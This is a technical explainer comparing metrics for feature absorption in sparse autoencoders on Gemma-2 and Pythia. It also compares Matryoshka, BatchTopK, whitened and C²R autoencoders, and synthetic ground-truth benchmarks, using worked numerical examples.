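To find the main latents, Chanin and colleagues train a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty and rank the latents by their weights. They then train sparse probes on the top latent, the top two, and so on. The top latent always counts as a main latent, and each further latent counts if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. In the SAE with separate latents for capital and lower-case L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later addition raised it by less than 0.01. Any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would have given the same answer for this SAE.

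This step prevents the metric from counting ordinary feature splitting as absorption, but only when the split latent raises F1 by more than the threshold. A latent for a small group of L words that adds 0.02 to F1 falls below the threshold, so it is not a main latent and its contribution can count as absorption.

### The original measure: a causal effect

The measure that Chanin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 counts a token as absorbed only if the model relies on another latent for the letter. For each letter, they take the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent, with a random sample of 200 if there are more. They then estimate how zeroing each active latent would change

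m = logit of the correct letter − mean logit of the other 25 letters,

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. Instead of ablating every latent in turn, they use integrated gradients, a method that approximates the effect from the slope of m as the latents go from a baseline to their actual values.

A token counts as absorbed if the latent whose removal lowers m the most meets two conditions. Its decoder direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the letter's probe, and removing it must lower m by at least 1.0 more than removing the second-ranked latent does. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

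The latent for the word "short" had an effect above 6 on that word, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases like this. They report that any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well, and that most absorbing latents have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe.

They also tried to change the letter the model names by setting the true letter's latent to zero and giving another letter's latent its usual value. This often worked in the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, but the averages combined tokens that switched completely with tokens that did not change at all. Absorption would produce such a pattern, because zeroing a latent that is already inactive has no effect.

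The measure undercounts absorption. It misses cases in which two latents share the absorbed letter, since neither has a clearly larger effect, and cases in which a main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. At around layer 18, attention heads copy the letter from the word's position to the position where the model will answer. After that, zeroing latents at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, so the measured absorption would be close to zero even if the SAE's latents had the same gaps as in earlier layers.

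### The SAEBench version: a projection

Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation for this reason. Their version follows an alternative that Chanin and colleagues sketched in an appendix, and measures how much of the letter's probe direction each latent supplies. They can compute it at any layer, and it also covers weak firing and shared absorption. They found by inspection that in some SAEs, most cases of absorption involved weak firing, shared absorption, or both.

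If p is the probe direction with length 1, a latent with value hᵢ and decoder direction wᵢ contributes hᵢ(wᵢ · p) along it. Let M be the sum of these contributions over the main latents and A the sum over the absorbing latents. Then

absorption = A / (A + M).

Suppose the activation for "short" has a component of 10 along the "starts with S" direction. The main latents contribute 6 and other latents contribute 3, so the absorption score is 3 / (3 + 6) = 0.33. The remaining 1 is missing from the reconstruction and does not affect the score. If the main latents were inactive, any positive contribution from the others would give a score of 1.

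A token receives a score only if the probe classifies it correctly and M is smaller than the activation's own component along p. Otherwise the main latents account for the whole letter and the score is 0. The score therefore drops abruptly when M reaches that component. For example, if the component is 10 and other latents contribute 3, a token scores 0.23 when M is 9.9 and 0 when M is 10.1. SAEBench averages the scores and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

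| | Causal measure | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Result for one token | Absorbed or not | A share from 0 to 1 |
| Main latents | Must all be silent | May fire weakly |
| Absorbing latents | One, with a clear lead | Several |
| Evidence required | A change in the model's answer | A contribution along the probe direction |
| Layers of Gemma-2-2B | 0 to 17 | All |

The causal measure therefore gives better evidence that the model uses the absorbing latent, while the projection score covers more kinds of absorption. Chanin and colleagues consider neither way of handling weak firing better in general. To judge whether a latent works as a classifier, they prefer to count only tokens on which it does not fire at all.

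### What the published thresholds let in

Three further settings decide which latents count as absorbing: the minimum share of the activation's component along the probe that they must supply together, the minimum cosine similarity between a latent and the probe, and the maximum number of absorbing latents. Karvonen and colleagues give defaults of 0, −1 and the size of the whole dictionary, which exclude nothing. With these defaults, every active latent outside the main group counts if its direction has any positive overlap with the probe.

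Chance alone gives about half of all directions a positive overlap. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, the typical size of a chance overlap is 1/√2304, or about 0.02. Suppose a good SAE has one "starts with S" latent, which contributes 6 out of 6.5. Forty unrelated latents are also active, each with a value of 10. Twenty have an overlap of 0.02 and contribute 0.2 each, and twenty have an overlap of −0.02 and contribute −0.2 each. Together they add nothing to the letter, but the score includes only the positive ones:

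| Rule for absorbing latents | A | Absorption score |
|---|---|---|
| Any positive overlap, no limit on number (printed defaults) | 4 | 4 / 10 = 0.40 |
| Only the largest contributor | 0.2 | 0.2 / 6.2 = 0.03 |
| Cosine similarity above 0.025, as in the causal measure | 0 | 0 |

If chance overlaps made up most of real absorption scores, absorption would rise with L0, because each additional active latent could add a small positive term. With eighty unrelated latents, the score in the example would be 8 / 14 = 0.57. But Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption falls as L0 rises. Chance overlaps therefore probably don't explain the main differences between SAEs, although they could still raise every score somewhat.

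The code may also be stricter than the printed defaults. A results file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, gives the absorption scores of a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 23 of Gemma-2-2B. For each letter it records the mean absorption share and a rate of "full absorption":

| Letter | Tokens | Main latents | Mean absorption share | Full absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
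| C | 2,679 | 1 | 0.517 | 0.548 |
| S | 2,827 | 4 | 0.232 | 0.280 |
| F | 1,188 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| K | 697 | 2 | 0.017 | 0.029 |
| X | 109 | 1 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Mean of 26 letters | | 1.4 | 0.124 | 0.109 |

The file does not define full absorption. If the term means that the main latents do not fire, the printed formula and defaults would give nearly every such token a score of 1. The mean share for K would then be at least 0.029, but it is 0.017. C and S show the same discrepancy. Either the program applies stricter thresholds to the share than the paper lists, or it counts some tokens as fully absorbed even though their main latents fire.

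The settings saved in the file don't resolve this, because they include the F1 threshold of 0.03 and the maximum k of 10 for finding main latents but not the three settings for absorbing latents. According to the PyPI page, the default configuration files reproduce the paper's results exactly, but the page doesn't list their values. Anyone who compares absorption scores from different sources should therefore confirm that the same version of the code produced them.

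Karvonen and colleagues describe the total score as a mean over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly, but the 0.124 in the file is a mean over letters, so the 109 tokens for X count as much as the 2,827 for S. Weighting the letters by their number of tokens gives 0.157. Scores also vary widely between letters, so an SAE with a low average can still have an unreliable latent for one letter.

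### Beyond the alphabet

Spelling is a convenient test, but few people need an SAE to find first letters. The LessWrong post *looking for feature absorption automatically* explains the practical worry that a latent that seems to detect deceptive behaviour might have an arbitrary exception, such as not firing for deception on Mondays.

In August 2026, Jakub Dvořák's *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* applied both approaches to another property of tokens, whether they begin with a capital letter. It is one independent author's post on his own blog, with code but no peer review. Dvořák first repeated the first-letter test on Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Absorption rose from 0.010 to 0.127 as L0 fell from 445 to 22, which agrees with the earlier finding that sparser SAEs absorb more. A last-letter test gave a similar curve.

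The two tests gave different results for capitalisation. Dvořák's projection test flagged absorption on 12 per cent of 130 tokens, compared with 3 per cent when he replaced the capitalisation direction with random ones. The 95 per cent intervals, 7.7 to 19.1 and 1.4 to 8.1, overlap slightly. The causal test found no absorption on 727 tokens in Gemma-2-2B or 273 tokens in Gemma-2-9B.

He ruled out two simple explanations for the zeros. Gemma-2-9B identified capitalised words with 91 per cent accuracy, so it could do the task. At the same layer and L0, the causal test found absorption on 4.5 per cent of tokens for spelling, a rate that would have meant about 12 of the 273 tokens. When he made the spelling task hard enough to lower the model's accuracy to about 90 per cent, the test still found absorption on 1.7 to 3.5 per cent of tokens.

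The spelling experiments also showed that the causal rate depends on how well the model does the task. It rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as accuracy rose from 53 to 97 per cent, while the projection rate stayed at about 0.60. A low causal rate in a weak model may therefore reflect the model's limited ability rather than a better SAE.

Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption on this property. However, his test flags a token when one latent outside the main group dominates the others by a factor of three, whereas the SAEBench score adds up the contributions of many latents. His result is evidence against treating a large projection as proof that the model uses a latent, but it doesn't show how much the SAEBench averages overstate absorption.

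The zeros also have more than one possible explanation. Dvořák suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents. The causal test requires one latent with a clear lead, so it would then return zero even if the model used all of them. Another possibility is that capitalisation is hard to absorb because most word latents don't distinguish case. The latent that absorbed "starts with S", for example, fires on both "short" and "SHORT", so it implies the first letter but not the case.

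The experiment covers one model family, one type of SAE and one property with enough tokens to analyse, and Dvořák describes the difference between 12 and 3 per cent as marginal. He was extending the work to other SAE types and a second property. Zeroing all the flagged latents together, instead of looking for a single dominant one, would test more directly whether the model uses them. If the model then got worse at judging capital letters, that would indicate shared absorption that the causal test did not detect, while no change would make a much stronger case that the projection test overcounts absorption.

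## What do the metrics show when autoencoders are compared?

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on most tests of disentanglement but ranked fifth of seven SAE types on the sparsity–fidelity frontier. They draw most of their conclusions from the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, where the differences between types are clearest.

### Two rankings

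At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU SAEs. Between 100 and 500, the first five were nearly level. The tests with labelled concepts put different types at the top:

| Metric | Best type | Worst type |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (L0 below 100) | BatchTopK | ReLU |
| SCR | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| TPP | Matryoshka | ReLU |
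| RAVEL | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | ReLU |
| Sparse probing with one latent | Matryoshka, or close to it | No clear last place |

The Matryoshka SAEs' lead holds at L0 values from 40 to 200 and often disappears above 200. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30 to 40 per cent over the other types on SCR and absorption. They rank Matryoshka SAEs first on sparse probing in their paper but call them "near best" on their project page. This discrepancy matters little because all types score within a narrow range on sparse probing.

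The frontier also gives the wrong order for other pairs. Gated SAEs recover more of the model's loss than P-anneal SAEs, but P-anneal SAEs consistently have less absorption. Karvonen and colleagues found the five types that fall between Matryoshka and ReLU hard to tell apart on most of the benchmark, although developers had designed them mainly to reconstruct activations better. In 2026, Chanin tested whether the smaller gaps exceed the noise in the metrics.

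The low ranking of ReLU SAEs depends partly on how they were trained. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer types. After Karvonen and colleagues improved their training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any type. The researchers believe the earlier SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead (never fired). A dead latent can't absorb anything, so an SAE can score well on absorption by leaving much of its dictionary unused.

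For Matryoshka SAEs, a cleaner comparison is available. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, built theirs on the BatchTopK design and trained them on the same data in the same order as the BatchTopK SAEs in SAEBench. The two differ only in the loss function. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results for Gemma-2-2B were:

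| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents that share one first letter, on average | 3 | 1 |

Nested training lowered explained variance by 2 percentage points and removed about 90% of the absorption. At higher L0 values, the model's predictions were about equally good with either reconstruction.

### How nested training works

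A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order. Bussmann and colleagues defined five dictionaries within their SAE, consisting of the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each training step has four parts:

1. Encode a batch of activations and keep only the largest latent values in the batch, as in any BatchTopK SAE.
2. Reconstruct each activation from the first 2,048 latents alone and compute the squared error.
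3. Add the contribution of the next group of latents, compute the error again, and continue until all the latents are in use.
4. Add up the five errors and adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the five values of m,

plus a small auxiliary term that TopK SAEs also use. A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one. Training therefore pushes the first group towards concepts that are useful on many inputs and leaves the rarer ones to later groups.

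The pig example shows how this protects a general latent. In that example, 15 per cent of inputs are ordinary mammals with activation m, and 5 per cent are pigs with activation m + g. Suppose the inner dictionary holds only the "mammal" latent and the outer one also holds the latent that fires on pigs:

| Expected squared error | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Inner dictionary ("mammal" latent only) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
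| Outer dictionary (both latents) | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With separate latents, the inner dictionary reconstructs m but not g for every pig, which leaves an error of 1 on 5 per cent of inputs. With absorbed latents, the "mammal" latent does not fire on pigs, so the inner dictionary misses m as well and the error is 2. An ordinary SAE is trained only on the outer error, which is zero in both cases, so sparsity favours the absorbed version.

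The nested loss also penalises partial absorption. If the "mammal" latent fires at 1 − δ on pigs instead of 1, the inner error is 0.05(1 + δ²), which rises from 0.05 to 0.10 as δ goes from 0 to 1. But absorption still frees an active latent that the SAE can use elsewhere, so nested training reduces the incentive to absorb without removing it.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child feature could occur only with its parent. When a child was present, the parent's latent stopped firing in an ordinary SAE but kept firing in a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions also matched the true features, with only slight overlap between them.

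The same contrast appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because the name now had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a general latent that still fired on the name.

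### The cost of small inner dictionaries

An inner dictionary is prone to hedging, like any narrow SAE. In the pig example, a single "mammal" latent tilts towards "pig" by about 17°. When the same latent also belongs to an outer dictionary with a second latent for pigs, the combined error at a tilt of θ is

0.30 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ).

The first term is the error on ordinary mammals, which counts twice because the "mammal" latent reconstructs them by itself in both dictionaries. The second term is the error on pigs in the inner dictionary. The outer dictionary adds no error on pigs because its second latent supplies whatever the first one misses. The sum is smallest at a tilt of about 9°, where it is 0.042, compared with 0.05 at no tilt.

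The outer dictionary therefore roughly halves the tilt but doesn't remove it. The "mammal" latent is a mixture of 0.99 "mammal" and 0.16 "pig". Switching it off on a pig would also remove 18 per cent of the "pig" direction. Nested training has therefore replaced absorption with a milder failure of isolation.

The first group in Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs has 2,048 latents, within the range of widths where Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured the most hedging in language models. The latents that nested training protects most from absorption are therefore probably the ones that hedging affects most.

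In one variant, Bussmann and colleagues blocked the training signal between dictionaries, so that each group of latents learned only from the error of its own dictionary. In the pig example, this would return the tilt to 17°. The variant had less absorption at low L0 values, but it did worse on SCR, sparse probing and loss recovered. Hedging would produce this pattern, although Bussmann and colleagues did not test that explanation.

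Their other variants show how the choice of dictionaries trades absorption against fidelity. They trained these SAEs on 200 million tokens and compared them with the standard Matryoshka design:

| Variant | Better than standard | Worse than standard |
|---|---|---|
| Three nested dictionaries instead of five | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten nested dictionaries | Absorption (slightly) | Loss recovered, automated interpretability |
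| More weight on the errors of larger dictionaries | The model's predictions | Absorption, SCR |

Bussmann and colleagues also offer evidence that Matryoshka latents mix concepts less. They measured how similar each latent's decoder direction was to that of the most similar other latent, and the average was much lower in Matryoshka SAEs than in BatchTopK SAEs. They then trained a second SAE on each SAE's decoder directions to see how far the latents could be built from shared parts. The second SAE explained 42 per cent of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55 per cent in the BatchTopK directions.

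These results are good evidence against absorbed and merged latents, which share directions, but they provide little evidence about hedging. In the pig example, the two tilted latents each mix both concepts but are exactly perpendicular, so a measure of overlap between latents would not detect the mixing.

On models trained to play chess and Othello, where the board state provides known concepts, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage over four other types and did somewhat worse above an L0 of about 150. Bussmann and colleagues suggest they did worse because 150 active latents is a lot for the chess model, which has only 512 dimensions. They give more weight to the Gemma results because they want SAEs that work on large language models.

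Nested training also takes about 50 per cent longer with five dictionaries. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Wider dictionaries

As width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every SAE type. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR at N = 20 fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs.

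Karvonen and colleagues found much the same in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs with up to a million latents for two sizes of Gemma 2. Wider SAEs reconstructed activations better and had latents that were easier to describe, but they scored worse on absorption, SCR and TPP. A researcher who chose the widest SAE for its reconstruction would therefore get one in which a few latents are less likely to capture a whole concept.

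Matryoshka SAEs have their largest lead at 65,000 latents, and the lead may shrink or vanish at smaller widths. This is because ordinary SAEs have more feature absorption and splitting as they get wider, so nested training has more to prevent.

SCR may fall in wider SAEs simply because the same N is a weaker intervention there. Twenty latents are 0.5 per cent of a dictionary of 4,096 but only 0.03 per cent of one with 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by comparing SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents at six values of N from 5 to 500. They report that the wider SAEs still scored lower in every type except Matryoshka. According to the caption of their plot, however, ReLU SAEs also improved with width, although their scores remained the lowest.

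The check doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because at every N the wider SAE still loses only a quarter as large a share as the narrower one. A direct test would compare equal shares, such as N = 5 in the narrower SAE and N = 20 in the wider one.

Other results suggest that the choice of N accounts for part of the fall. In the December 2024 release, narrow TopK SAEs with a low L0 were clearly better at a small N. When Karvonen and colleagues took each SAE's best score over N = 10, 50, 100 and 500, they saw no clear advantage for wider SAEs, though the narrow ones may have kept some of their lead. In Chanin's audit, two Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths also scored very differently at N = 10 but almost the same at N = 100.

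Zeroing a latent only matters on inputs where it is active, and two SAEs with the same L0 have the same number of latents active on average, whatever their width. The share of the dictionary zeroed is therefore probably the wrong thing to compare. A fixed N becomes too small when the concept is spread across more latents. This is feature splitting, the explanation Karvonen and colleagues favour.

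The absorption results are harder to attribute to the choice of N, because that metric doesn't ablate a fixed number of latents and already allows for some splitting.

Training length could also contribute, because Karvonen and colleagues gave every width the same number of tokens. They scored TopK and ReLU SAEs with 16,000 latents at several points in training and found that many metrics had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens, a tenth of the total. Short training is therefore unlikely to explain much at that width, but they warn that larger dictionaries may benefit from longer training.

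### Exceptions by sparsity, model and type

The metrics disagree about the best L0:

| Best L0 | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Low | Automated interpretability |
| Moderate | SCR, sparse probing (for most types) |
| High | Loss recovered, absorption, TPP, RAVEL |

TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because a low L0 forces several concepts into each active latent. This agrees with the synthetic experiments, where correlated features were mixed when L0 was too low. However, the same explanation should apply to SCR, which zeroes latents in the same way as TPP, and SCR scores were not highest at such a high L0.

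The preference for a higher L0 may come partly from the metrics. RAVEL runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding the reconstruction error back, so an SAE with a higher L0 has an advantage because it reconstructs more accurately. TPP does add the error back, but an SAE with random weights and about 9,000 active latents scored relatively well on an early version of the metric. A high TPP score at a high L0 may therefore reflect the number of active latents more than how well they separate concepts.

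Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise between the metrics. This recommendation doesn't show that language models have that many active features per token.

In Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. The patterns on SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption all differed from those in Gemma-2-2B, while the reconstruction results were similar. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the differences to Pythia-160M, which may represent professions, demographics and spelling too weakly for the tests to work. If so, the metrics can't be used to rank SAEs on small models. But they did not test this explanation separately, and the benefit of nested training may instead be specific to some models.

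ReLU SAEs were the weakest type on most metrics, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores of all on sparse probing with one latent. A ReLU SAE can therefore have a latent that detects a profession well and still do badly when an experimenter ablates latents to remove information about that profession, because other latents may encode it too.

### Whitening the activations

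Changing the input can affect the scores as much as changing the type of SAE. In a language model's activations, some directions vary far more than others, and many entries are correlated. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, removed both properties before training. Whitening converts an activation x to

z = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation, the columns of E are the directions of greatest variance (the principal components), and the diagonal matrix D holds the variance along each of them. The formula subtracts the average, expresses the result along those directions, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every coordinate then has a variance of 1 and none are correlated.

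The SAE encodes and decodes these whitened values. Its output is then converted back to the original scale, and training minimises the error on that scale. Sarawatula and Klindt argue that correlations in the data can make the sparsest dictionary differ from the true one. In a simulation with two features in two dimensions, they tried about a million possible dictionaries. Without whitening, the sparsest dictionaries were not the closest to the true features, but with whitening they mostly were.

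They then trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening, and averaged the scores over both models and all settings:

| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR (N = 20) | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP (N = 20) | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Sparse probing (one latent) | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
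| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

In ReLU SAEs, whitening raised SCR by 54 per cent and TPP more than fourfold, while explained variance fell by 5 per cent. In TopK SAEs, neither SCR nor TPP changed significantly. ReLU SAEs with whitening still scored lower on both metrics than TopK SAEs without it.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that ReLU SAEs benefit more from whitening because they can spread a concept over latents of varying strength, whereas TopK SAEs discard the weaker ones. A difference in L0 could also explain some of the gain, because TPP tends to rise with L0. The experimenter sets the L0 of a TopK SAE directly, so whitening does not change it. The L0 of a ReLU SAE depends on how the sparsity penalty compares with the size of the activations, which whitening changes. Sarawatula and Klindt used the same three penalty settings with and without whitening and do not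 report the resulting L0 values. They would have to compare ReLU SAEs at equal L0 to show that whitening itself separates concepts better.

The gain in sparse probing is more convincing because it was about 7 per cent in both types of SAE, including TopK SAEs, where L0 was fixed. This is another case in which fidelity and concept detection moved in opposite directions. But SCR and TPP did not improve in the TopK SAEs, so better detection did not make concepts easier to remove.

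### Penalising overlapping latents

*C²R* (2026) tries to reduce absorption without lowering fidelity as nested training does. It adds a penalty to the training loss of an existing SAE type, BatchTopK in most experiments. The penalty is computed from pairs of latents over a whole batch of inputs, whereas the usual sparsity constraints apply to a single input or to the total number of active latents.

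For each latent, the method finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. It adds the norms of the two latents' values over the batch (each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared values) and multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity between the directions. If the similarity is zero or negative, the pair adds nothing to the penalty.

In a batch of 100 inputs with 15 ordinary mammals and 5 pigs, the pig example gives:

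| | Separate latents | Absorbed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the "mammal" latent | √20 = 4.47 | √15 = 3.87 |
| Norm of the "pig" latent | √5 = 2.24 | √10 = 3.16 |
| Sum of the norms | 6.71 | 7.04 |
| Squared cosine similarity | 0 | 0.5 |
| Penalty for the pair | 0 | 3.5 |

In the same example, the L1 penalty is lower for the absorbed latents, but the new penalty is higher for them. This is partly because the new penalty compares norms, but mostly because it penalizes similar decoder directions.

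The experiments used SAEs with 65,536 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The results are averages over five training runs at an L0 of 100. OrtSAE is an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The KL score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's predicted probabilities, and 1 is perfect.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
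|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL score | 0.9621 | 0.9597 | 0.9615 | 0.9628 |
| Absorption | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Main latents per first letter | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Average similarity to the nearest latent | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

C²R reduced absorption by about two-thirds compared with BatchTopK, at equal fidelity. The paper's discussion of these runs says C²R had the best absorption score, but Matryoshka SAEs had about half as much absorption as C²R. Their KL score was the lowest of the four, a loss of only 0.002 to 0.003. Anyone who can accept that loss would get less absorption from Matryoshka's nested training.

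The low similarity between latents is weaker evidence for C²R, because the method trains for it directly. The penalty also applies whether latents are similar because of absorption or because two true features have overlapping directions in the model itself. For example, if a model represents "Einstein" partly along its direction for "physicist", the penalty would push the two latents apart and make them less faithful to the model. *C²R* acknowledges that the method may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

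SCR and TPP are a more independent test. On both, *C²R* reports better scores for its method than for TopK, BatchTopK and OrtSAE, and scores comparable to those of Matryoshka SAEs. This also supports the original claim for nested training, because a separate group trained the SAEs for *C²R* on a different text collection, whereas Karvonen and Neel Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the Matryoshka paper. However, the reduction in absorption did not improve RAVEL scores.

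## How can disentanglement be tested beyond a few labelled concepts?

The SAEBench tests with labelled concepts examine only a small fraction of an SAE's latents. With N = 20, SCR ablates about 160 latents over its eight class pairs, and TPP ablates 200 over its ten classes. Sparse probing uses at most 175 latents for its 35 tasks, and the absorption test adds a few dozen main latents for the letters of the alphabet. Even with no overlap, these are less than 1 per cent of a dictionary with 65,536 latents. RAVEL's mask can copy more latents, but only for six attributes. Most of the remaining latents could mix concepts with little effect on the scores.

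Researchers have tested disentanglement beyond a few labelled concepts by training SAEs on activations whose true features they know, or by measuring properties of the whole dictionary that can be computed without labels.

### Known features in real models

In 2024, two groups looked for models whose features they could largely list in advance. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, then checked whether latents detect facts about the board, such as a knight on a particular square. A program can derive these facts from the moves, so exact labels take almost no effort to produce. But the researchers still decide which facts to test. If a model represents an Othello disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, a perfect latent for "mine" will look like a poor latent for "black". Board games also lack most of the concepts found in ordinary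 text.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda built a supervised dictionary and compared SAEs with it on a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. Earlier work had identified the attributes that matter in this task, mainly the two names and their order, so the researchers could compute a direction for each attribute from labelled prompts. Their SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised directions did. This method needs a task that researchers already understand in detail, and it covers no more concepts than the labelled tests do.

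### Generating activations from known features

Experimenters who generate the activations themselves know every feature. Most earlier synthetic data sets were small, and each paper made its own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, offer a standard one with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their program produces each activation in five steps:

1. Draw a random number for each feature, with weak correlations between features, and switch on those whose numbers exceed a threshold. The thresholds are set so that common features occur on up to 40 per cent of inputs and the rarest on 0.05 per cent.
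2. Switch off any feature whose parent is off. This applies to 10,880 features arranged in 128 trees, where each parent has four children and each tree has three levels below its root.
3. If several children of one parent are still on, keep one at random.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
5. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add the results, plus a constant vector.

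On average, 34 features are active at once. The trees create the conditions for absorption, and the correlations do the same for hedging. The data also has superposition, because it has 21 times as many features as dimensions. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

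They recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents.

### GT-MCC and GT-F1

The benchmark has two main scores for latents, which Chanin calls GT-MCC and GT-F1 (GT stands for ground truth and MCC for mean correlation coefficient). GT-MCC compares directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the similarity within pairs:

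GT-MCC = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|, summed over the matched pairs.

Here wⱼ is a latent's decoder direction, dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it, and both have length 1. The number of pairs, n, is the number of latents or of features, whichever is smaller.

GT-F1 measures how closely the firing of latents matches that of true features. It pairs each latent with the true feature whose direction is most similar, computes the latent's F1 score as a detector for that feature, and averages the scores over all latents. Two latents can be paired with the same feature.

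The two scores can disagree. Suppose the true features are "French" and "chemistry", with perpendicular directions, and each is present on 100 of 1,000 inputs. Three SAEs with two latents each might score as follows:

| SAE | Decoder directions | When the latents fire | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Exactly right | The "French" latent misses 50 French inputs; the "chemistry" latent also fires on 100 inputs without chemistry | 1.00 | 0.67 |
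| B | Each tilted 30° towards the other feature | Exactly when their features are present | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| C | Both exactly along "French" | Both exactly when French is present | 0.50 | 1.00 |

SAE A has the right directions for editing but unreliable detectors. SAE B has perfect detectors, but its "French" latent adds 0.5 units of "chemistry" for every 0.87 units of "French", so ablating it would disturb both concepts. SAE C has no latent for chemistry, but GT-F1 does not reflect this because both latents have "French" as their best match. A good SAE therefore needs both scores to be high.

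Even an SAE with 4,096 latents can reach the maximum of 1. Chanin reached it with an SAE built by hand from the directions and exact strengths of the 4,096 most frequent features.

### Which SAE types recover the features?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs at each. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite poor explained variance, as they do on SAEBench. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well.

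Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but scored poorly on both measures of recovery, GT-MCC and GT-F1. They pick latents one at a time by finding the decoder direction that best fits the activation, subtracting that latent's contribution, and repeating this on the remainder until they have picked their allotted number of latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by lowering the number of dimensions, the explained variance of these SAEs rose while both recovery scores fell. They conclude that the more flexible encoder uses chance overlaps between features to improve reconstruction without finding the features.

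No type of SAE came close to a perfect GT-F1. The best Matryoshka SAEs reached about 0.88, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Some of this gap may come from thresholds, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a threshold for each probe but counted a latent as firing at any value above zero. Raising L0 improved recall and lowered precision, as it does for SAEs trained on language models.

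The ranking of SAE types mostly stayed the same when the data changed, including with stronger correlations and deeper trees. But when feature strengths varied widely, ordinary ReLU SAEs had the best GT-MCC.

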